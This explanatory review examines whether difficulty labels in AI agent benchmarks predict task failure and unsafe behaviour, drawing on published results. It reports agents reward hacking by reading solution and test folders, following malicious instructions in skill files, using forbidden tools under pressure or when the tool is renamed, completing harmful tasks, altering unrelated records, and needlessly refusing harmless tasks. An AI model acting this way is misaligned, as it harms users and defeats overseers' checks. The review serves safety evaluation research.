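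Human labels matched model results more closely on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems with levels from 1 to 5. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) estimated each problem's difficulty from the results of 140 models. The median estimated difficulty rose with the human level overall and in most subjects. Exceptions included level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra.

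These medians describe whole levels. Qu and colleagues report no correlation for individual problems, and the estimated difficulties within a level varied more at higher levels.

### All-or-nothing scoring

A task can also become harder to pass without any part of it becoming harder to do. Many verifiers run several checks and pass a run only if it meets all of them. If each of n checks has a chance q of passing and the checks are independent, the chance of passing the task is

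P(pass) = qⁿ.

An agent that passes each check 90% of the time passes a task with three checks 73% of the time and a task with eight checks 43% of the time. If a developer labelled the first task "easy" and the second "hard", the pass rate would fall as expected, even though the agent was equally reliable at every check.

The same effect magnifies differences between agents. Most of the tasks Huang and colleagues built have six parts that an agent must pass in a row. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the parts it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six parts, those rates compound to success rates of 47% and 16% for the whole task.

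Real tasks lie somewhere between two extremes, one where checks fail independently and one where a single mistake makes them all fail together. In the second case, the agent in the example would pass 90% of the time whether the task had three checks or eight.

### Pass rates and average scores in CLASHarness

If extra checks are the main reason agents fail, the pass rate should fall much faster than the average share of checks that agents pass.

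*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for 600 generated tasks, with about 5.5 required checks per task. In these tasks, other agents give the tested agent outdated or false information, such as a report that a software update succeeded when a chart shows it failing. The tested agent has to find the truth, fix the problem and hand over the work properly.

The difficulty levels depend on the length of a reference solution that the generator has actually carried out. Up to nine steps counts as easy, 10 or 11 as medium, and 12 or more as hard. These are the averages for 15 models at their highest reasoning setting:

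| Level | Tasks passed | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 23.7% | 56.6% |
| Medium | 19.6% | 60.0% |
| Hard | 8.8% | 45.3% |

The pass rate fell from easy to medium tasks for 14 of the 15 models, but the average share of checks passed rose for all 15. The medium tasks look harder only under all-or-nothing scoring. The generator derives the checks from the reference solution, so longer solutions probably have more checks, which would explain the pattern.

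Agents did worse on hard tasks than on easy ones by both measures. The share of checks passed was a fifth lower, and the all-or-nothing pass rate was almost two-thirds lower. All-or-nothing scoring therefore made a real decline look larger than it was.

Another comparison in the same study had a similar result. When agents had to resolve a conflict instead of just investigating it, their pass rate fell by 18.2 percentage points, after an adjustment for changes in comparison tasks. Their average score fell by only 7.9 points, which could be due to chance.

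Failures on CLASHarness's checks weren't independent overall. GPT-6 Astra passed 66.7% of the checks, which would mean passing 13.8% of tasks if failures were independent. It actually passed 28.7% of tasks because its failures tended to occur in the same ones. Lai and colleagues found this clustering mainly in short tasks. In tasks of 12 or more steps, one failed check barely raised the chance of another, so the simple formula that assumes independence should work better there.

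### How far the number of checks explains ERP-Bench

ERP-Bench's verifier applies an average of 56 checks to an easy task, 73 to a medium one and 123 to a hard one. Across all interfaces, agents met every constraint in 41.5% of runs on easy tasks, 25.1% on medium tasks and 11.4% on hard tasks.

If all checks were independent and equally easy to pass, the success rate on easy tasks would imply a rate of 0.415^2.2, or 14%, on hard ones. The actual rate is 11.4%, so under these assumptions the number of checks would account for about nine-tenths of the drop from easy to hard tasks.

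This estimate is too high, partly because it assumes all the agents are equally good. If half the runs came from agents that met every constraint in 75% of easy tasks and half from agents that did so in 8%, the average would still be 41.5%. But the formula would predict rates of 53% and 0.4% on hard tasks, for an average of 27%. The number of checks would then explain only about half of the fall. The real agents varied about this much. Over all tasks, the share of runs that met every constraint ranged from 59.2% for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent to zero for the weakest computer-use agents.

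The extra checks are also mostly of one kind. Each additional customer adds about five checks, on things like the order's quantity, price and budget. Coding agents were good at this part of the work. Only 13.1% of their failed runs had a demand or sales error, while 68.9% had a timing error, so doubling the number of checks would have much less than doubled their risk of failure. Browser agents made demand or sales errors in 66.0% of their failed runs, so the extra customers probably hurt them more.

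ERP-Bench's average scores don't directly show what share of constraints agents met, because they also depend on whether a run met every constraint. A run that breaks any constraint gets at most 25 points out of 100, in proportion to the share it met. If runs that met every constraint averaged about 95 points, the published scores imply that agents met roughly 66% of constraints on easy tasks and 48% on both medium and hard tasks. These estimates are rough because crashed runs and a few other kinds of runs score zero.

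The individual constraints in medium tasks seem to have been harder to meet than those in easy tasks. Agents met about the same share of constraints on hard tasks as on medium ones, but the share of runs that met every constraint fell by more than half. Much of that drop may be because hard tasks have more checks. Breaking down the results by check type and difficulty level would give a firmer answer.

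Failures that come from a large number of checks still matter, because a company that needs 30 orders filled correctly has a problem if one is wrong. But a difficulty label that reflects the number of checks mainly measures how much an agent has to get right, and a developer could get the same information by counting the checks.

### What set the better labels apart

ERP-Bench's labels describe settings that are certain to appear in the finished task. If a pattern calls for at least 20 customers, the program creates at least 20. The labels on the generated terminal tasks came from a request or from an earlier version of the task, and nothing guaranteed that the finished task would match them. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the task writers could judge the tasks they had written, and their ratings predicted task success much better.

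The size of the differences between difficulty levels probably mattered too. ERP-Bench's hard patterns can have five to eight times as many customers as its easy ones, plus a production plan. In the financial questions, a higher level might add only one more clause or calculation, which most models could handle.

Difficulty labels also need to measure something that is hard for agents, and school grades mostly don't. An agent can often combine extra operations in one script, but it can't easily avoid steps that depend on what it has just read. This is probably why depth predicted failure on terminal tasks when turn count did not.

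ERP-Bench's labels look more predictive than those on terminal tasks partly because the researchers checked them differently. ERP-Bench reports that average pass rates fall as labeled difficulty rises, while the weak results on terminal tasks are correlations across individual tasks. TMax's hardest level would stand out in a chart of average pass rates, and ERP-Bench's labels might look less predictive if they were checked by correlation across individual tasks.

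One ERP-Bench check comes close to measuring unsafe failure. It tests whether the agent left 80 to 200 unrelated customers, suppliers and products unchanged. *Anchor* reports failures of this check only as part of a broader category and doesn't break them down by difficulty level. The check also belongs to a part of the score worth 15 points out of 100, so an agent could alter unrelated records and still score 85 or more.

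## Why agents can look safer on harder tasks

On ERP-Bench, agents completed fewer of the business tasks labelled "hard". In a safety test, this can lower the rate of harm, because long harmful tasks are also hard to complete. A difficulty label based on length may then rank tasks in the wrong order, with fewer unsafe failures on the tasks labelled harder.

### Willingness and competence

To carry out a harmful task, an agent has to be willing to start it and able to finish it:

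P(harm) = P(engages) × P(completes, given that it engages).

Suppose the hard tests in an invented suite hide their harmful purpose better than the easy ones and also take more steps. The better disguise makes agents more likely to engage, and the extra steps make them less likely to finish. A weak agent and a stronger one are equally willing, but they differ in skill:

| Agent | Label | Engages | Completes, if it engages | Does harm | Tries and fails | Declines |
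|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | easy | 40% | 90% | 36% | 4% | 60% |
| Weak | hard | 60% | 40% | 24% | 36% | 40% |
| Stronger | easy | 40% | 95% | 38% | 2% | 60% |
| Stronger | hard | 60% | 85% | 51% | 9% | 40% |

The weak agent does less harm on the hard tests, so the labels look reversed for it but right for the stronger agent, even though the tests and the agents' willingness are the same. A developer who checked the labels only on the weak agent might drop the hard tests, where the stronger agent does the most harm.

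Both agents engage 1.5 times as often on hard tests as on easy ones. Harm therefore falls only if an agent's completion rate on hard tests is less than two-thirds (1/1.5) of its rate on easy tests. Harm falls for the weak agent, whose ratio is 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44, and rises for the stronger one, whose ratio is 0.85 / 0.95 = 0.89.

The formula assumes that an agent needs skill to cause harm, so it fits harmful requests better than the folder test, where one careless command can delete a protected file. *RiOSWorld* (2025), a benchmark of risky tasks for agents that operate a computer, scores the agent's intention separately from the outcome. Agents that intended to reach the risky goal failed in 64.59% of cases, but some agents reached it without intending to. For tests like these, the formula needs another term for accidental harm, which a lack of skill could increase.

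### How much competence matters in real results

In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) used 36 tasks to test coding agents that control a robot arm. Human annotators classed each run as harm, refusal or a failed attempt. No agent refused any task, so the harm rate depended only on how often agents succeeded. GPT-6 Astra did harm in 72% of runs at low reasoning effort, 75% at medium (a difference of one task) and 94% at high.

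Willingness and competence can also change together. In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on 716 coding tasks and reported incapable runs separately. Between DeepSeek-V3 and the newer V3.2, the share of incapable runs fell from 26.1% to 13.8%, while the rate of harm in the remaining runs rose from 72.4% to 79.6%. The rate of harm over all runs therefore rose from about 54% to 69%. It would have risen to 62% if only the share of incapable runs had changed, so the drop in incapable runs accounts for roughly three-fifths of the increase.

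A more direct test is to make the same cases harder and see how harm changes. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, collected 700 moments from real phone use when the next action could be safe or unsafe. In one, the user wants to download a song and the screen asks for a paid subscription. Asking the user first is safe, and tapping "subscribe" is unsafe. An agent that does neither, for example by tapping somewhere irrelevant, has failed to do anything useful.

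On 200 of these cases, the researchers removed the screenshots. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while the rate of useless ones rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. The unsafe rate fell mainly because more actions were useless. Among the other actions, which were either safe or unsafe, the unsafe share hardly changed, from about 20% to 18%.

Tang and colleagues also picked out 102 hard cases using only properties of the tests, such as whether the safe and unsafe choices were both taps on the screen. All eight models took unsafe actions less often on these cases than on the main set. AutoGLM 9B took no unsafe actions because it did nothing useful in any of the hard cases.

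Inability doesn't explain the whole pattern, since four of the models did something useful more often on the hard cases. The hard cases also test a partly different risk, because they leave out those where the right response is to end a harmful task. Three of these four models took unsafe actions in 67% to 70% of cases with harmful instructions.

### Length and concealment in OASIS

*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OASIS, a test suite that varies a task's length separately from how well its purpose is hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the 435 tasks, 375 harmful and 60 harmless. Experts then reviewed them, and the researchers settled disagreements.

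Each harmful task has one of three lengths, measured by the number of tool calls required, and one of three levels of concealment. Each of the nine combinations has 40 to 44 tasks. At higher levels of concealment, the harmful request is part of a plausible workflow or comes with a persuasive justification. One medium-length, high-concealment task involves installing monitoring software, searching employees' posts for signs of burnout and emailing outside recruiters. The experts marked two of its six steps as harmful.

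Eight models did the tasks under two conditions. In one, they chose from 53 simulated tools themselves. In the other, the researchers supplied the correct tool for each step, and the model only had to fill in the details. The harm progression score is the share of a task's harmful steps that the agent carried out, so 0 means none and 1 means all. These are the results with the temperature set to zero for the refusal rates, along with each model's overall harm progression score:

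| Model | Refused harmful tasks, choosing tools | Refused harmful tasks, tools supplied | Refused harmless tasks, choosing tools | Refused harmless tasks, tools supplied | Harm progression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 91.5% | 8.3% | 18.3% | 0.137 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 76.0% | 95.2% | 10.0% | 35.0% | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74.4% | 93.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9% | 73.1% | 15.0% | 18.3% | 0.341 |
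| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.5% | 63.2% | 3.3% | 0% | 0.300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 78.1% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.2% | 70.1% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.689 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% | 8.3% | 0.789 |

When models chose their own tools, they refused less often as concealment increased, at nearly every task length. Task length had no such consistent effect, and many models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest.

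Ma and colleagues call agents' tendency to look safer on harder tasks the "Complexity Paradox". They argue that long tasks exceed an agent's ability to plan and that the resulting failures show up as refusals. If so, the refusal rate measures competence as well as willingness, and agents look safer on longer tasks without being safer.

### Do the refusal rates include inability?

The researchers don't explain how they classified runs as refusals, so they may have counted some stuck agents as refusing. But several of their results suggest that, for most models, few of the refusals came from agents that couldn't do the task.

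If agents that got stuck counted as refusing, they should also seem to refuse harmless tasks, which come in the same three lengths. When choosing tools themselves, Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused none of the 60 harmless tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused one, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused two. Even if both of DeepSeek's refusals were among the 20 longest tasks, that would suggest a false refusal rate of only about 10% on long tasks. This estimate is rough because harmful tasks may be harder to plan than harmless ones of the same length.

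The exception is Qwen3-32B, which refused a slightly larger share of harmless tasks (19.0%) than of harmful ones (16.0%). Its refusals of harmless tasks fell by more than half when it was given the tools. Many of its apparent refusals could therefore be failures to plan.

When agents were given the correct tools, refusals of harmful tasks rose for all eight models, by 7 to 43 percentage points. Supplying the tools removes much of the planning, so false refusals should become rarer. Some may have disappeared, with a larger rise in real refusals hiding the change.

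An agent that can't plan a long task would probably make a few tool calls before giving up, but six of the eight models refused after starting in only 0.8% to 5.6% of tasks. GPT-5 did so in 57.1% and GPT-5-Mini in 40.0%, so inability is harder to rule out for those two.

If the tasks DeepSeek-V3.1 refused contributed no harmful steps, its harm progression score implies that it carried out about 0.300 / (1 − 0.565) = 69% of the harmful steps in the other tasks. The steps it left out may well include failures, and if so, OASIS did not count those failures as refusals. The same calculation gives 95% for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, so it could have failed at only a few of the harmful steps in the tasks it didn't refuse.

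Longer tasks may get more refusals because a longer plan gives an agent more evidence of what the user wants. Ma and colleagues raise this simpler explanation before presenting their results. A longer plan can also give an agent more chances to stop. If an agent has an independent 10% chance of refusing at each harmful step, it refuses 19% of tasks with two such steps and 41% of tasks with five. These extra chances would matter mainly for the GPT-5 models, which often refuse partway through.

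Reading a sample of the refused long tasks would show whether the agents objected to them or got stuck. Reporting harm progression at each length would show whether agents did less harm on longer tasks, which can't be determined from the overall scores.

### Why supplying the tools raised refusals

Qwen3-235B-Thinking refused 27% of harmful tasks when it chose its own tools and 70% when the researchers supplied them. Ma and colleagues think that planning competes with safety judgment, so an agent busy choosing tools is less likely to notice or act on a danger. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) offers some indirect support. It reports that with longer contexts, a larger share of refusals came after the agent had started work, especially for Grok 4 Fast. But handling a long context is different from having to choose tools.

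The supplied tools may also have revealed the harm. A request presented as research looks more suspicious if the tools supplied with it create an account under a false name and send email from it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that most models refuse a harmful aim when it is stated openly, but refuse much less often when they have to piece it together from fragments. The models could accurately piece together harmless aims, so the drop in refusals wasn't simply due to poor comprehension. A list of the right tools could help the agent infer the harmful aim.

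One of Ma and colleagues' checks counts against this explanation. They asked each model beforehand whether the harmful tasks involved potential harm, and the models put the probability above 99%. That seems to leave little for the tools to reveal. However, the question itself may have prompted the models to look for harm, and an ordinary request doesn't include that question.

GPT-5-Mini refused 10% of harmless tasks when it chose its own tools and 35% when the researchers supplied them. Neither explanation accounts for this increase. A lighter load should make the model better at recognizing harmless tasks, and those tasks have no hidden harm to reveal. Something about the supplied tools may have made it more cautious in general.

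A further experiment could describe the upcoming steps to the agent but still require it to choose the tools. If refusals rose as much as in OASIS, a lighter planning load could not be the main reason for the increase.

### Scoring refusal, inability and safe completion

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated safety on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step requests, as one minus the average share of the grading criteria that an agent met. This score leaves out refusals, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the highest score of the 18 models, 0.89.

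That score probably reflects both a tendency to refuse and limited ability. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused much more often in AgentHarm's multi-turn runs than in single-turn ones. The model also had the lowest task-completion scores of those in the study.

For the folder test, five outcomes would separate these cases:

| What the agent does | Outcome |
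|---|---|
| Tidies the folder and keeps every protected file | safe completion |
| Stops or asks because it has no safe way to finish | justified refusal |
| Stops although it has a safe way to finish | needless refusal |
| Tries to tidy the folder but gets stuck, without harm | inability |
| Deletes or alters a protected file | unsafe failure |

Test designers can tell a justified refusal from a needless one only if they record whether a safe path exists. *AURA-Eval* (2026) records this for each test. It also examines the agent's response when the risk appears and again just before the risky action, so late changes in the agent's decision are visible.

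Other recent benchmarks separate some outcomes but merge others. Hu and colleagues distinguish safe completions from justified refusals, but they group needless refusals with inability. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) distinguishes agents that block a risk and abandon the task from those that block it and finish safely. Zhou and colleagues add an "inconclusive" verdict, which they gave to 128 runs. The agent hadn't completed the task in 117 of those, so counting all 128 as safe would mostly have given credit for unfinished work.

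A harmless version of each harmful task helps measure competence. In the invented suite, suppose the weak agent completes 40% of the harmless versions of the hard tests. Dividing its 24% rate of harm by 40% gives 60%, the share of hard tests on which it engages. This works only if each harmless version is about as difficult as the harmful one.

*SafeArena* (2025) pairs each of 250 harmful web tasks with a similar safe task. GPT-4o completed 22.8% of the harmful tasks and 34.4% of the safe ones. The ratio of these rates implies that it attempted about 66% of the harmful tasks, while its measured refusal rate of 31.4% implies 69%. The two estimates are close, but they cover only one model.

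*SafeArena* also reports refusals, failed attempts and completed harm separately. Human annotators reviewed the runs of two models on 150 harmful tasks:

| Outcome | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen-2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at once | 18.8% | 0% |
| Refused later | 45.1% | 0.7% |
| Tried and failed | 29.9% | 77.1% |
| Completed the harm | 6.2% | 22.2% |

Qwen-2-VL-72B failed to complete 78% of the harmful tasks, but almost never because it refused. Of the tasks each model didn't refuse, Claude completed 17% and Qwen 22%. Most of the difference in harm therefore came from Claude refusing more often.

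*V³AST-Bench* counts a risky test only if the agent passes the harmless version in all four runs. It then rates the result unsafe if the agent does harm in any of four risky runs. Using the Codex harness, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both passed 97.2% of the harmless versions, but Qwen3.8-Max did harm on 24.3% of the risky tests that counted and GPT-5.6-Sol on 63.6%. A difference in basic competence can't explain that gap.

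However, this filter can distort comparisons between difficulty levels. A weak agent will probably fail more of the harmless versions at the hard level, leaving the hard tests it finds easiest. Developers should therefore report how many tests remain at each level. An agent can also fail a harmless version by needlessly refusing it, and *V³AST-Bench* doesn't distinguish such refusals from inability.

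If outcomes are recorded separately, a developer can compare the difficulty label with willingness and with competence. The developer would see that the weak agent caused harm on 24% of the invented hard tests and tried but failed on another 36%. If a later version could finish every task it started and refused no more often, it would cause harm on 60% of these tests.

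## Do pressure and concealment levels predict unsafe behaviour?

Longer harmful tasks can lower the rate of harm because agents get stuck before finishing them. Some designers avoid this problem by making the safe choice harder. They put the agent under pressure, hide the danger better, or set a task so demanding that a forbidden shortcut becomes attractive. These changes test the agent's choices more than its skill, so difficulty labels based on them should in principle predict unsafe failures better than labels based on task length.

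### Pressure

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate the 979 scenarios in *PropensityBench*, which cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or spreading its influence). In each scenario, the agent has a safe tool and a forbidden tool, either of which is supposed to complete the task. The agent's instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, so the agent can finish only by using the forbidden one. The forbidden tool needs no input, so even a weak agent can use it.

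An agent that doesn't use the forbidden tool receives up to 12 messages, each applying more pressure than the last. There are six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, offers of power, shrinking resources, threats to the agent's existence, and weaker oversight. Each scenario runs once with each kind, for a total of 5,874 tests. The agent gets up to 12 turns at each level, and the run ends when it uses the forbidden tool or completes the last level.

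On average, 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of tests without pressure and in 46.9% by the end. The table shows six of them. The rates for levels 1, 4 and 8 are estimates, calculated by multiplying a model's final rate by the share of its failures that had happened by that level:

| Model | No pressure | By level 1 | By level 4 | By level 8 | By level 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 6% | 9% | 10% | 10.5% |
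| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 7% | 11% | 12% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 14% | 22% | 36% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 31% | 71% | 77% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 58% | 77% | 78% | 79.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 63% | 68% | 73% | 75.2% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 29% | 40% | 44% | 46.9% |

The rates rise for every model, but they could not have fallen, because each one includes all failures at earlier levels. It is more informative to look only at runs with no earlier failure and measure the share that fail at each level. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this share was about 34% at level 1, 10% at level 4 and under 1% at level 8. For GPT-4o, it was about 11% at level 1, 2% at levels 2 and 3, and 3% to 6% at each later level. The share did not rise steadily for any of the 12 models.

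A run reaches level 8 only if the agent has already resisted seven messages, so the runs at that level probably include a larger share of scenarios in which the agent resists easily. The results therefore don't mean that mild pressure works better than severe pressure.

Each level also gives the agent another chance to fail. GPT-4o failed in 4.7% of tests before any pressure. If all 13 levels (including the one without pressure) had the same risk, its final rate would be 1 − 0.953¹³, or about 46%, which is almost exactly the observed rate. GPT-4o's final rate alone is therefore no evidence that pressure had any effect, although the jump at level 1 suggests that the first message did matter. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 39%, half the observed 78%, so pressure or repeated errors clearly made that model less safe.

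Sending some agents 12 neutral reminders would help separate the effect of pressure from that of repetition. A developer would need to start fresh runs at each level to compare the levels.

Even then, a higher level would reflect several changes at once. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) divides each kind of pressure into five components. As deadline pressure rises, the time left shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, the stated consequences of delay become more serious, the resources on offer increase, and the sender changes from an automated system to a top executive.

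Renaming the forbidden tool was a much simpler change and had a clearer effect. The researchers gave it a harmless-sounding name, such as "use synthetic data" instead of "use fake data", but kept its function and the warning about it the same. The average failure rate rose from 46.9% to 64.2%. It rose for all 12 models, although Gemini 2.0 Flash's increase of 0.9 points could be due to chance. For four models, the new name increased failures more than all 12 pressure messages had. Claude Sonnet 4's failure rate, for example, rose from 12.2% to 47.1%.

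When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time. The pressure levels therefore mainly test whether an agent follows a rule it knows, while the concealment levels test whether it notices the danger.

### Concealment

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, tested whether agents follow malicious instructions in skill files, which users install to teach an agent how to do a particular kind of job. Hu and colleagues reran the benchmark on 13 models and reported four tiers, which they ordered from easiest to hardest to detect. If that order is right, agents should follow the malicious instructions more often at each successive tier:

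| Tier | Average of 13 models | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 47.2% | 20.7% | 46.3% | 84.1% | 6.1% |
| Normal | 40.2% | 23.0% | 54.7% | 60.4% | 0.8% |
| Legit | 40.7% | 28.1% | 58.3% | 66.9% | 0.0% |
| Warning | 15.5% | 8.6% | 14.4% | 36.7% | 0.0% |

The order held for none of the 13 models. The "Warning" tier, supposedly the hardest to detect, had the lowest rate for 12 of them and tied for lowest for Claude Opus 4.6. Even across the first three tiers, the rate rose at each step only for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.

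This is because the tiers don't measure concealment. Hu and colleagues describe "Legit" skill files as imitating legitimate ones and "Warning" files as disguised with safety-themed text. But in the original benchmark, these names refer to rules in the agent's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). The "Legit" rule authorizes the action, the "Warning" rule forbids it, and "Normal" has no rule. The skill file is the same in all three. The number of cases fits this reading, since the rerun's 499 cases equal 82 obvious ones plus 139 ambiguous ones counted once under each of the three conditions.

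A low rate in the "Warning" tier is expected, because agents took the action less often when the operator had forbidden it. In the "Legit" tier, taking the action is correct, so it shouldn't count as a successful attack.

The comparison works fairly well as a test of explicit rules. In the original study, forbidding the action lowered the rate for 10 of 11 models, and the average fell from 42.5% to 30.3%. Authorizing it had less consistent effects. The rate rose for seven models but fell from 26.6% to 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, apparently because the model treated the authorization as a sign of an attack.

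Only the "Obvious" cases differ from the other tiers in obviousness, but they also involve much more harmful actions. Kimi-K2.5 followed the obvious instructions more often than the ambiguous ones with no rule, and DeepSeek-V3 did the opposite. Because obviousness and harmfulness change together, these results can't show the effect of concealment.

Concealment probably makes unsafe behaviour more likely when the kind of harm stays the same. When agents had to open a second file to see the harmful content, the rate at which they carried it out rose from 53.8% to 71.8% in ambiguous cases and from 53.7% to 62.8% in obvious cases.

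Hu and colleagues' own coding tasks also include hidden warnings, like the side note in the folder test. In one group of tasks, the only sign of danger is in the project's files, such as a comment in the code. All 13 models did harm more often in this group than in the other two. The average rate was 82.5%, compared with 68.3% in a group where agents could choose a risky shortcut but had no such warning. The groups contain different tasks, so the location of the warning may not explain the difference, but agents did not reliably find and follow the warnings.

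### Forbidden shortcuts on hard tasks

Reward hacking means passing a task's checks in a way that defeats its purpose, for example by copying the answer. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. A monitor recorded whether the agent opened those files. Each of five agents did the tasks with no added instruction and then with four increasingly specific ones. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened the files:

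| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any vulnerability | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid any information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't open solutions or tests | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Don't read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

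Four agents opened the files less often as the instruction became more specific, except that GLM-5.2 opened them in one more run at the last step. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often after a general warning than after none. Only the added instruction changes between rows, so this is good evidence that how plainly a rule is stated affects how hard it is to behave safely. This supports the folder test's setting for how clearly it states the protection.

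Some of the drop may come from a change in what counts as misbehaviour. An agent with no added instruction may not realize the files are off limits. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it.

Roth and colleagues also compared easy, medium and hard tasks in the runs with the general warning about vulnerabilities. On average, agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. But the researchers based these difficulty levels on how long agents took to solve the tasks in the runs that banned reading the folder, not on a designer's labels. Tasks solved in up to five minutes were easy, those that took five to 15 minutes were medium, and those that took longer or were never solved were hard.

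The result therefore links measured task difficulty to measured unsafe behaviour and doesn't test a label set in advance. Solve time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because some tasks involve training a model or compiling a large program, and an agent may spend much of the time waiting. Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the same tasks, has difficulty ratings from the people who wrote the tasks. Since all the run records are public, someone could check whether those ratings predict hacking too.

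Hard tasks had more unsafe behaviour here because opening a file takes almost no skill, while solving the task honestly takes a lot. In a long harmful request, by contrast, carrying out the harm is the difficult part. Before predicting whether unsafe behaviour will rise or fall with labelled difficulty, a designer should ask whether the harmful action is easier or harder than the safe one.

Half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run, so agents didn't usually turn to the files as a last resort. An agent may judge early that a task is hard enough to justify a shortcut, or it may find the folder while looking around.

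### Task success and harm in control tasks

The same difficulty level can lead one agent to cause more harm and another to get less done. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six games, each with three difficulty levels, for agents that learn by trial and error. The games use the engine of the video game Doom. They reward agents for doing the task and score unsafe events separately.

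One training method, PPO, optimises only reward and ignores cost. Another, PPOPID, adjusts the penalty for unsafe events to keep the cost near a set limit. The table shows their results in Collateral Damage, where the agent must hit moving targets without hurting bystanders, and Precipice Plunge, where it must climb down a cave without falling too far. The cost limit is 5 in the first game and 50 in the second.

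| Game | Level | Reward, ignoring cost | Cost, ignoring cost | Reward, limiting cost | Cost, limiting cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral Damage | 1 | 78.6 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 5.0 |
| Collateral Damage | 2 | 53.6 | 61.1 | 27.2 | 5.1 |
| Collateral Damage | 3 | 34.9 | 84.4 | 14.5 | 5.0 |
| Precipice Plunge | 1 | 243 | 476 | 232 | 44 |
| Precipice Plunge | 2 | 325 | 608 | 162 | 51 |
| Precipice Plunge | 3 | 487 | 894 | 54 | 50 |

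In all six games, the agents that ignored cost did more harm at level 3 than at level 1. The cost-limited agents earned less reward at each higher level in every game, while their costs stayed near or below the limit. A developer who tested only cost-limited agents could conclude that the levels are unrelated to safety.

More harm at a higher level doesn't always mean that safe behaviour is harder there. In Precipice Plunge, the reward for agents that ignored cost doubled between levels 1 and 3, while the cost per unit of reward fell slightly, from 1.95 to 1.84. Level 3 may simply give agents more opportunity for both progress and harm. In Collateral Damage, however, the cost per unit of reward rose from 0.52 to 2.42, so each success came with far more harm.

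These levels also change several things at once. Settings such as the number and speed of the targets vary, and higher levels can add new features. In a game about carrying weapons to a base, level 2 adds obstacles, and level 3 adds worthless decoys and acid pits.

### Severity and difficulty

The cost score in these games depends on both the number and severity of unsafe events, because a longer fall adds more to the score than a shorter one. A higher score at level 3 could therefore mean more falls, longer falls, or both.

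Severity is how bad an unsafe failure would be, and difficulty is how likely the agent is to have one. In the folder test, making the protected files the only copies increases severity but doesn't make the warning easier to miss. It might make the test easier, if agents take more care when more is at stake.

Test designers who assume that more severe scenarios are harder may rank them incorrectly. In the pressure tests, models used the forbidden tool in 34.1% of biology scenarios, 43.5% of chemistry scenarios, 52.8% of self-proliferation scenarios and 55.5% of cybersecurity scenarios. Biology had the lowest failure rate even though its scenarios include some of the gravest possible harms, such as engineered pandemics. Severity may not explain these differences, since the domains also differ in other ways. For example, Sehwag and colleagues suggest that extensive training on code makes models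 better at spotting shortcuts in cybersecurity tasks.

A developer needs to know both severity and difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of destroying a contract worth 100 units and a 20% chance of deleting a draft worth 1 unit. The expected loss is 1 unit for the contract and 0.2 units for the draft, even though the agent is 20 times as likely to delete the draft. If one label combined the two measures, the developer couldn't tell whether "hard" meant a likely failure or a severe one.

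The comparisons in these studies differ in how much they change at once:

| Comparison | What changes | Does severity change too? | Effect on unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure level | several pressures, the sender and the number of chances to fail | no, the forbidden tool stays the same | more failures in total, but no steady rise from level to level |
| Name of the forbidden tool | the name | no | more failures for all 12 models |
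| Obvious or ambiguous instruction | how obvious and how harmful the action is | yes | differs between models |
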